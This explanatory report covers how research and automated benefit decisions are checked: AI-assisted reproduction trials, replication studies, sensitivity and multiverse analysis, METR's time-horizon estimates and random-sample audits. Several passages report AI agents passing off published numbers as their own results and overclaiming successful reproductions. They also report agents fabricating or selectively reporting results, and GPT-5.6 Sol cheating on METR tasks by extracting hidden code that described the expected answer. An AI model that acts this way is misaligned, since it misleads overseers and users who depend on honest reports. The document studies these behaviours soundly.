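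Some teams worked without AI, while others could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, people were not supposed to read the article, code or data, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT and follow its guidance. A major error was one that could affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable.

| | People alone | People with ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
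| Reproduced the numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with and without ChatGPT were about equally good at reproducing the numbers, but those without it found more than twice as many major errors. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance. The trial does not establish why ChatGPT made people worse at finding major errors, but they may have left part of the search to it. The advantage of working without AI was greatest among teams that used the statistics program Stata.

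Even the best teams missed most of the errors. On average, teams missed 85 percent of the errors the organizers knew about. The trial's estimates imply that people working alone missed nearly 80 percent, although 94 percent of these teams had reproduced the numbers. A journal that only re-runs code before publication should therefore not assume that the code is correct.

The results for AI are out of date because the teams used the versions of ChatGPT available in 2024, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues regard the 37 percent as a lower bound, partly because a purpose-built system could try several approaches at once. Participants also received no reward for doing well, so the trial may underestimate what motivated people can find.

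### What AI agents achieved in 2026

Newer agents can open files, install software, run code and correct their own mistakes without a person stepping in. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) had such agents re-run the original authors' code. Kohler and colleagues withheld the code, so their agents had to rebuild each analysis from a summary of its methods. Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents whatever the original authors had released, which for some papers included the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

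| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Kohler and colleagues | Salunkhe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Re-run | Rebuild without code | Re-run, retrain or rebuild |
| Papers | 54 in social science | 48 in economics and political science | 100 in machine learning |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7, Muse Spark 1.2 |
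| Best success rate | 93.4% of 221 tasks, 78.0% of papers in full | 91% of coefficients had the right sign, over 80% were within 1.96 standard errors | 41% with code, data and weights, 27% without weights, 15% without code |
| Common causes of failure | Missing software packages, file paths that work only on the authors' computer | Incomplete descriptions in papers, agents' own mistakes | Results outside the tolerance, rebuilt methods that the agent never checked |

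These percentages are not comparable. Alizadeh and colleagues used only results that had come out the same in three manual runs, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Their 93.4 percent therefore measures how well an agent handles data and code that already work. The agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, achieved that figure, while Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1 percent. Codex gave no answer for 17.8 percent of the tasks, and about a quarter of the answers it did give were wrong.

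Kohler and colleagues' best agent, which used GPT-5.4, got the right sign for 91 percent of the coefficients it produced. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing that every coefficient was positive would have been right 68 percent of the time. If the coefficients it failed to produce are counted as misses, the share falls to about 78 percent.

An AI model identified causes for most of the discrepancies, and attributed them to incomplete papers more often than to the agents. People who checked a sample agreed with its choice of cause in only 33 of 49 cases, so the exact share due to each cause is uncertain. When the same agent rebuilt the same paper, 25 to 32 percent of the coefficients moved by more than 1.96 standard errors between runs. A mismatch from a single AI rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

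In the machine learning study, each of the four agents attempted all 100 papers once. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody had repeated the experiments by hand on the same computers, so the cause might have been the agent, the hardware, chance or the original paper. In another 63, the agent wrote the method itself but checked no part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their computing allowance on average, so more computing time alone would probably not have helped much. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so its low rates may not apply to them.

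Agents have improved since 2024. Alizadeh and colleagues note that the best agent at that time scored only 19 percent on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an earlier set of re-run tasks, and Salunkhe and colleagues describe those tasks as now effectively solved. But in all three of the 2026 studies, success meant matching the published number. An agent would therefore have scored as well for repeating a faulty result as for repeating a sound one, and would have lost marks if its rebuild avoided the original mistake.

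### When the agent can see the answer

An agent can also match a number without doing the work. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with the ten impossible tasks, where the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Each agent made 30 attempts, three per task.

| What the agent had | Claude Code, correct | Codex, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 100% | 100% |
| The paper as well | 63% | 90% |
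| The paper and a request to match its results | 70% | 60% |

In the wrong answers, the agents tended to present a number from the paper as their own result. But over all 221 tasks, access to the paper slightly improved both agents' scores, so a journal that looked only at the overall score would have concluded that it should always provide the paper.

The request in the last row told agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. Alizadeh and colleagues compare Claude Code's result with this request to the 100 percent in the first row and conclude that the request led the agent to invent results. But the agent in the last row also had the paper, so the second row is the better comparison. Claude Code did slightly worse there, without the request, though the difference is only two attempts out of 30. The request does seem to have made Codex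 do worse.

The agents' own reports are not reliable either. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, while a separate AI auditor that examined the logs and outputs confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. The auditor also makes mistakes, although its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

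A journal or agency can avoid much of this by giving the agent only the code and data, and having a separate program compare the agent's output with the published number. Rebuilds are harder to protect because the agent needs a description of the method, and someone has to remove the results from that description first.

### How often research done by people holds up

Judging how reliable automated research is requires comparing it with research done by people. In April 2026, Nature published three large studies of social and behavioural science that provide a baseline. Two of them cover papers from 2009 to 2018, before researchers had today's AI tools.

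Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample of 600 papers. Only 144 had available data. For another 38, the researchers obtained the source data and reconstructed the data set. They assessed 143 papers and could reproduce 53.6 percent precisely. The share rises to 73.5 percent if a result within 15 percent of the original effect also counts.

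Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, found a higher rate, more than 85 percent. Their paper is the published version of the study of 110 papers described above. The choice of papers probably explains much of the difference. Miske and colleagues also got better results in economics and political science than in other fields, and better results for journals that require authors to share data.

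The third study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, using either newly collected data or existing data that the original authors had not used. The new result was statistically significant in the same direction as the original for 49.3 percent of the papers and in the opposite direction for 9.7 percent.

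The effects were also much smaller, with a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent. Small samples in the replications do not explain this well, because most were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time.

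The success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, depending on which of 13 definitions of success the researchers applied. The highest rate comes from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original positive result a second time. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies within the replication's margin of error, a test that a replication can fail by finding a larger effect.

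A failed replication does not prove that the original contained a mistake, because the replication may itself be faulty or circumstances may have changed. The researchers give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama. A later team could use Obama again or the current president, and either choice might change the result. The original claims were also all positive findings, and an estimate that was high partly by luck will tend to be lower the second time.

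For these reasons, about half is a reasonable baseline for how often positive findings in these fields replicate, but it is not an error rate. There is no equivalent figure for papers that AI systems write. Salunkhe and colleagues say it is an open question whether these systems' results hold up under independent verification.

### What repetition costs and who pays

A re-run is cheap compared with the original research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals. The American Economic Association, which checks code and data before it publishes a paper, spends about $750 per article on its data editor's work.

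Agents could lower these costs. Suppose a journal checks 100 papers a year at $365 each, or $36,500 in total. If an agent could reliably confirm 78 of them, Claude Code's rate for whole papers, staff would have to check only the other 22, for about $8,000 plus the cost of running the agent. The real saving would be smaller, because that rate comes from papers whose code was known to work, and staff would still have to look for coding errors in all 100 papers.

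Machine learning experiments need more computing power. The attempts in Salunkhe and colleagues' study cost $12.21 each on average, but because most of them failed, the average cost per confirmed reproduction was $66. Four fifths of the money went on computing time. The figures exclude the cost of the work people did to select the papers and check the grades.

Replication usually costs far more because it requires finding or collecting new data. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that repeating a study in psychology or medicine typically costs almost as much as the original. The replication study in Nature was part of SCORE, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It involved 865 researchers and nearly 3,900 articles, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). Few universities or journals could pay for anything similar.

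The people who do the checking often get little in return. Participants in the ChatGPT trial received co-authorship but no pay, while Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the project. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a finding that, after a paper fails to replicate, only 3 percent of the articles that cite it mention the failed attempt. A researcher who spends a year on a replication may therefore have little effect on how others use the original paper.

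An agency that rebuilds its own rules pays for the second programmer, but the main benefit goes to claimants who would otherwise lose money. The cost can still be modest. Once the second version of an income rule exists, running every month's claims through both versions takes almost no staff time, and clerks have to look only at the claims where the results differ.

In research, the easiest improvement is probably for journals to collect the data and code before publication, because authors usually don't keep promises to provide them later. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of 1,800 papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request, and 93 percent did not.

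## Testing how far the result depends on its assumptions

Unlike a re-run or a rebuild, a sensitivity test deliberately changes some of the original choices. It has four steps:

1. List every choice between the raw data and the result, including those the software makes by default.
2. Mark the choices for which a competent person could defend an alternative.
3. Change those choices and recalculate the result.
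4. Report the full spread of results and the choices that caused it.

The claimant whom the example agency refused in May had wages of $900, a tax refund of $600 and an income limit of $1,200. If the agency counts the whole refund as that month's income, the total is $1,500 and the claim fails. If it spreads the refund over a year, the total is $950, and if it ignores the refund, the total is $900, so the claim succeeds in both cases. Staff can use this test to find which line of the rules to check against the law, but not to decide which treatment is lawful. HMRC could have learned something similar by recalculating its Child Benefit pilot without the early employment check.

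### One change at a time

The test that takes the least work is to change one choice, record the result, and restore the original choice before changing the next. Ten choices with two options each need only 11 calculations, including the original. However, this method misses interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another.

Suppose a second claimant earns $1,150, pays $150 for childcare and receives a $150 gift. The agency deducts the childcare and ignores the gift, so it calculates an income of $1,000. Removing the deduction or counting the gift would each raise this to $1,150, which is not enough for a refusal. Making both changes would raise it to $1,300, which is over the limit. Finding every such case among ten two-option choices takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 calculations.

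### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs at once and works out how much of the variation in the result comes from each. The first-order Sobol index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here Y is the result, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is its average when Xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. If this average changes a lot with Xᵢ, the index is close to 1.

For example, let Y = X₁ + 2X₂, where the two inputs are independent and have the same variance v. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so

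Var(Y) = v + 4v = 5v

S₁ = v ÷ 5v = 1/5

S₂ = 4v ÷ 5v = 4/5

The two indices add up to 1 because the inputs do not interact. If instead Y = X₁ × X₂ and both inputs average zero, fixing either input at any value leaves the average of Y at zero. Both first-order indices are then zero, even though nothing else affects Y. Analysts therefore often also calculate a total-effect index, which includes the interactions an input takes part in. In this example, it is 1 for both inputs.

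The indices also depend on how far the analyst lets each input vary. If X₁ had four times the variance of X₂, each index in the first example would be 1/2. An analyst who gives a doubtful assumption a very narrow range will make it look unimportant.

### Every defensible combination

A multiverse analysis repeats a study's analysis with every combination of defensible choices. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to do this for 324 finance papers, all based on natural experiments. These are events, such as a new trading rule, that affected some firms and not others.

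For each paper, one agent tried to reproduce the main estimate, and another listed the choices behind it and the options for each. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options in total, and running every combination would have required more than 10²³ calculations. A separate agent therefore rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, picked the four to eight choices it considered most important, and fixed the method of testing significance. An agent calculated the results only after that agent had made these decisions, for a median of 192 combinations per paper.

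On average, 68 percent of the combinations gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25 percent also had a p-value below 0.10. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) This does not mean that three quarters of the findings are false, partly because the agents usually had to rebuild the data and could reproduce only 42 percent of the main estimates. In papers whose main estimate they reproduced, an average of 41 percent of combinations met both criteria, compared with 14 percent in the rest. A real effect can also lose statistical significance when an option adds noise, and Gao and Xiao think no study is likely to hold up in every combination.

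The analysis is more useful for identifying which choices matter. In 50 of 306 papers that reported an effect, the result depended on a single choice, with the claim holding in at least half of the combinations of the other choices under one option and in at most a tenth under another. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome.

### Changing the input to an opaque model

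People who rely on an opaque model can't list the choices inside it, but they can test whether its answer changes when they make changes to the input that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the documents, rewording a sentence or replacing the claimant's name. Order can matter a great deal, as it did for the AI research system that usually picked the first data sets on a list.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that AI data analyses differed between runs even with identical settings, so the example agency should first run the same claims twice without changing anything. If 10 of 1,000 answers differ between identical runs and 60 differ when the agency reverses the order of the attachments, the order probably accounts for about 50 of the 60.

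If a claim has only one right answer and the model's answer changes when an irrelevant detail is changed, the model was wrong at least once, but the test doesn't show which time. If the answer stays the same, it could still be wrong both times. The agency should also make changes that ought to alter the answer, such as raising the wages above the limit, because a model that always grants the claim would pass every test that changes only irrelevant details.

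### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need rather than the time the model takes. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

METR has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and each model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the success rates:

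p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t the length of the task, h the 50 percent horizon and β the slope. If t = h, the exponent is zero and p = 1/2. With a larger β, the probability of success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with h = 12 hours, it is 3 hours if β = 1 and about 71 minutes if β = 0.6.

In March, METR (2026) published an examination of these modelling choices, after correcting a mistake in the calculation. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data determine the upper part of its curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

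METR also tried assumptions that were not mistakes. The table gives some results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Change | 50% horizon | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours | |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | Steeper, because it no longer has to allow for failures on easy tasks |
| Use one slope for all AI models | Just over 8 hours | Steeper than the slope fitted to this model alone |
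| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours | Falls to 50% sooner, because the longest tasks are probably overestimates |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours | Falls to 50% sooner, mainly because it loses five research tasks the model did well on |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours | Combines the last two effects |

The second row implies that a model that never failed a short task would have a horizon three hours shorter than the real Opus 4.6, even though it would be strictly better. This is because the fitting method heavily penalizes failures on tasks where the curve predicts almost certain success. If the predicted probability of success is 0.999, a single failure adds −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 to the loss, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a task with even odds. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the whole curve and move the 50 percent point toward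 longer tasks.

The noise correction shows why changing one assumption at a time is not enough. It lowers the horizon by 36 percent with the usual curve but by only 6 percent if all models share one slope. It is also the least certain adjustment, since the true effect could be anything from zero to a 60 percent reduction. To estimate it, METR added noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, according to its January update, METR (2026).

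METR concluded that reasonable modelling choices mostly give estimates within its published margins of error, which are often a factor of two in each direction. It considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty. But nearly all the alternative modelling choices lower the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6, so their effects do not cancel out. In METR's tests, the curve with the common slope best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, which is some reason to prefer eight hours to twelve.

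### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The spread became much wider in June. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

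METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column applies each method to an invented task on which a model succeeds honestly in two attempts, fails honestly in two and cheats in four.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Success rate on the invented task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2 of 8, or 25% |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2 of 4, or 50% |
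| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | 6 of 8, or 75% |

Counting these attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, lowers the curve enough to reach 50 percent within the range of task lengths tested. Counting them as successes keeps the curve above 50 percent even for the longest tasks. It then crosses 50 percent beyond 270 hours, but METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so the crossing point depends entirely on the curve's assumed shape. Discarding the attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Curves with very different slopes then fit about equally well, and the top of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

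All three methods can give misleading results. The model may have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. If it cheated mainly on tasks it could not solve, discarding those attempts overstates its ability. The highest figure depends on treating finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work.

METR said none of its estimates was robust because they depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. It added that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That judgment best fits the lowest estimate, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

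The underlying problem is that the task set has too few long tasks, and better statistics cannot make up for this. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at almost every task in it.

### Many AI analysts, one data set

Researchers can also test how much a result depends on analytic choices by giving many analysts the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine did not.

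In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents. They used the soccer data and two other data sets, four AI models and five prompts, and told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. The prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as made-up results.

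The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the most encouraging one, depending on the data set. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs that used the two prompts asking for supporting results, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The agents differed in which other variables they controlled for, how they calculated standard errors, and whether they combined data from different years.

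Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect of belief alone. They gave agents opposing views on a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 between human researchers with opposing views.

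In the logs, the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, but drifted apart as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next. At the end, the agents also tended to report models that suited their assigned view. Agents with a favourable view of immigration more often measured new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less often the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones. The long search may explain why belief mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment.

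Reviewers could not have caught this from the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses, and most of the human experts agreed on 31 of the 40 they checked. Each analysis may well be sound on its own, but a reader who sees only one does not know about the other 99.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports a study in which 150 agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund. Some agents measured trading volume in dollars and found that it had risen by about 6.1 percent a year, while others measured it in shares and found that it had fallen by 4.6 percent. Both can be right, since the dollar value of trading rises with the share price. The choice of measure accounted for 95 percent of the variance between agents. This figure is similar to a first-order Sobol index, although the agents' choices were not independent.

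The AI model mattered too. To measure market efficiency, all the agents running on Claude Opus used one type of statistic, while 87 percent of those on Claude Sonnet used another. This difference supports the advice in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* to run an analysis many times with models from at least two companies.

Agreement between agents can also be misleading. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of the agents' results almost unchanged. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80 to 99 percent among those using the same kind of measure, but mostly because they copied those reports. On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

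### Who chooses the variants

A tester who wants a result to look solid can leave out the variants that would overturn it. Of ten papers from a management journal that Gao and Xiao examined in the same study, five made a specific claim about robustness or a diagnostic check that their own data did not support. A tester who wants to discredit a result can add poor variants. If all eight sound variants support a finding and the tester adds 24 poor ones that don't, support falls from 100 to 25 percent. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, cite a warning that multiverses can become analytic "black holes" when their variants aren't justified.

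The usual way to keep testers from choosing variants by their results is to list the variants in advance and have someone else rate them before anyone sees a result. The list may still be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of the 1,120 choices found in one set of AI analyses fell outside the categories the researchers had prepared. They propose building the list from the code of many completed analyses instead.

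Two careful testers may also disagree. Gao and Xiao had an AI model from a second company repeat their assessment of the ten papers, and it reached the same overall verdict on six. For one paper, 10 percent of the first model's variants supported the conclusion, compared with 46 percent of the second's, because the second model did not propose adjusting for a trend that began before the event under study. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models.

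Miao and colleagues reply by having many agents generate the variants. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review and used them to define an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among them. The m-value is twice the share of analyses that are at least as extreme as the reported result in the same direction. If 100 of the 4,392 are at least as extreme, m = 2 × 100 ÷ 4,392 ≈ 0.046. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected from random choice among the analyses.

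Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It may also reflect differences between people and AI, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents' analyses used. The reliability of the m-value depends on the collection of analyses used to calculate it.

### Stable but wrong

A result can stay the same in every variant and still be wrong if all the variants share the same fault. The example agency could change its reading program, its AI model and the order of the documents, and it would still refuse the same 200 people under its income rule. All 150 agents in the trading study estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend, which their instructions may have encouraged. In an earlier study, 58 percent of the human teams had used relative changes. Because every agent fitted a straight line, comparing their results would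 not have revealed a problem with that method.

Researchers can look for shared faults by constructing a case with a known answer. For example, they can remove the effect from the data and check that the analysis finds nothing. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, but agents with opposing views still reported results 0.8 percentage points apart. A gap about 40 percent as large as the original could therefore arise without any real effect.

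Two of the ten management papers failed tests of this kind. In the first, 91 of 192 variants of the analysis supported the published conclusion, which made it one of the more stable results. But 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the action that supposedly caused it. The second paper relied on random assignment, so Gao and Xiao could redraw the assignment and repeat the analysis with no real effect to find. The paper's method still produced, on average, about four fifths of the published estimate.

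A planted case can itself be flawed. For another of the ten papers, an agent tested a policy's effect by pretending the policy had started on other dates, but it chose dates so close to the real one that the real effect contaminated the comparison. A reviewing agent noticed this, and the p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.035 after the dates were moved.

The example agency could have tested the new rule with planted cases in February, after staff loaded it and before it took effect. Suppose staff had invented 20 claims, three of them with one-off payments, and worked out the right answers from the law. The rule wrongly refuses 80 percent of claims with such payments, so the chance that it would have decided all three correctly is 0.2³ = 0.008. Staff would almost certainly have found the fault before anyone lost money, provided that they had thought to include one-off payments and had not taken the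 answers from the faulty rule itself.

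## Checking a random sample of decisions by hand

In a decision audit, auditors decide a random sample of real claims again from scratch. This can reveal errors, including ones that nobody expected, whereas staff can plant test claims only for situations they have thought of.

### Running an audit

The auditors should first write down what counts as an error. At the example agency, refusing someone who qualifies is clearly an error, but a correct refusal with a confusing letter may or may not be. This choice can change the measured error rate from a few percent to almost 100 percent, as it did in the audit of survivors' benefits described below. The definition also has to name the version of the rules that applied when each decision was made, because a decision that was right in March may break a rule introduced in May.

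The next step is to list every decision in the period, whether or not anyone has questioned it. An audit of appealed cases alone cannot give the overall error rate, because people who appeal usually have some reason to think the decision is wrong. The list should include grants as well as refusals, and its length should match the number of decisions the agency has reported. Lindeman and Stark (2012) recommend that officials do a similar check before an election audit by comparing the list of stored ballots with the published total.

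The auditors then draw the sample at random, preferably in a way that outsiders can check. For a 2011 election audit in Merced County, California, four people each contributed two digits to a seed, and a published method turned the seed into a list of 198 ballots. No one person could control the selection, and any observer could repeat the calculation to check the list.

Auditors should decide each case without seeing the pipeline's answer, since automation bias affects them too. They also need the original documents. If they work from the facts that the reading program copied into the database, they will repeat its misreadings.

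Auditors make mistakes of their own, and these matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose the example agency's auditors catch every wrong decision but also object to 1 percent of the correct ones. They would report an error rate of

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

or about 3 percent, and a third of the "errors" would be theirs. A second auditor should therefore check each disagreement.

The last step is to estimate the error rate and its uncertainty. If the sample has n cases and a share p̂ of them are wrong, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

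p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

With 20 errors in 1,000 claims, the interval is 2 percent plus or minus 0.87 points, or roughly 110 to 290 wrong decisions a month. If the agency repeated the audit many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many cases. The formula is unreliable when the sample contains only a few errors, so statisticians use more cautious methods in that situation.

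The same steps work in research. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, used an AI model to search 19,405 records of academic papers for those about decision trees, a type of prediction model, and it kept 8,386. A human reviewer judged a sample of 1,000 records from the merged search results, and the researchers used audits of this kind to adjust their counts. A reviewer who checks only the papers the AI kept can't tell how many relevant ones it rejected.

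### How many cases to check

An agency may only want to know whether a fault exists. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong. One randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. To have a probability C of seeing at least one error, the auditors need

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ C

Moving the terms around and taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient sample:

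n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At the example agency's 2 percent error rate, the auditors need to check 149 randomly chosen cases to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3, rounded up).

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for 95% confidence | Cases needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
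| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so a sample of 149 works about as well for a million claims as for 10,000. This makes audits relatively cheap for large agencies.

A sample of 149 will contain about three errors on average, which is too few to measure the rate well. But with a good log, auditors may need only a single wrong refusal to find the cause of a systematic error. They would learn much less from one clerk's slip.

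If the sample contains no errors at all, the rule of three gives a limit on how many there could be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and using the approximations ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the auditors find no errors in a random sample of 150 decisions, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 2 percent. This agency could still be making almost 200 wrong decisions a month at that rate.

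### Sampling some groups more heavily

Only 250 of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims include a one-off payment, so a random sample of 150 would contain about four of them. If staff already suspect a problem with such payments, they can divide the claims into two groups, or strata, and draw 75 from each. Suppose they find 60 errors among the claims with one-off payments and none among the other 9,750. Dividing 60 by 150 would give an error rate of 40 percent, which is far too high because the sample contains so many claims from the small group. The auditors have to weight each group's rate by its share of all claims:

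(250 ÷ 10,000) × (60 ÷ 75) + (9,750 ÷ 10,000) × (0 ÷ 75) = 0.02

This gives a precise estimate of the errors that staff suspected, but a poor estimate of any others. By the rule of three, up to 4 percent of the larger group, or 390 claims, could be wrong. That is nearly twice as many as the known fault affects.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the accuracy of an audit's estimate depends on how the sample is divided among groups. They grouped AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated thousands of audits. One model, GPT-5.5, had answered 80.54 percent correctly. With 200 answers checked, the typical error in the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 when larger groups got more.

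Checking the same number of answers from each group was less accurate than an ordinary random sample of 200, which would have been off by about 2.8 points, because too many checks went to groups with few answers. The model's stated confidence did not have to be accurate, since it was used only to sort the answers into groups, and each group was weighted by its size.

### Survivors' benefits: two error rates from one sample

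The VA Office of Inspector General used a stratified sample in its April 2026 review of automated decisions on survivors' benefits, which the Department of Veterans Affairs had been phasing in since May 2020. The review covered decisions from September 2023 to August 2024. Early tests had suggested that mistakes were more likely when high blood pressure was a cause of death, so the inspectors sampled 80 of the 1,003 decisions of that kind and 80 of the other 7,485. After allowing for cases outside the scope of the review, they estimated that the system had granted about 8,100 claims.

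| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all decisions | 90% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 | At least 7,969 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 | At least 7,020 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | 5,654 to 7,332 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 | 124 to 713 |

From the first row, the inspectors concluded that at least 8,000 decisions or letters, nearly all of them, had a legal or procedural deficiency. The rule of three gives almost the same minimum. If all 160 sampled decisions are deficient, at most about 3 ÷ 160 = 1.9 percent of all decisions are not, so at least 7,967 are deficient.

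Wrong payments were much rarer. The inspectors reported that at least 2 percent of decisions led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. In some of these cases the system granted the benefit for a death unrelated to military service, failed to verify that the claimant was eligible, or used the wrong start date. The evidence supported most of the grants, so a decision could be among the 8,000 deficient ones and still give the survivor the right answer.

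The 2 percent error rate is a cautious minimum, so the other 98 percent of payments were not necessarily correct. The inspectors used the minimum because nine errors are too few for a reliable estimate. Their best single estimate of the errors was 418 decisions, or about 5 percent, and $6.7 million. Neither rate can be compared directly with the 34 percent error rate that the same office found in benefit reductions processed by staff, because the inspectors were looking for different errors.

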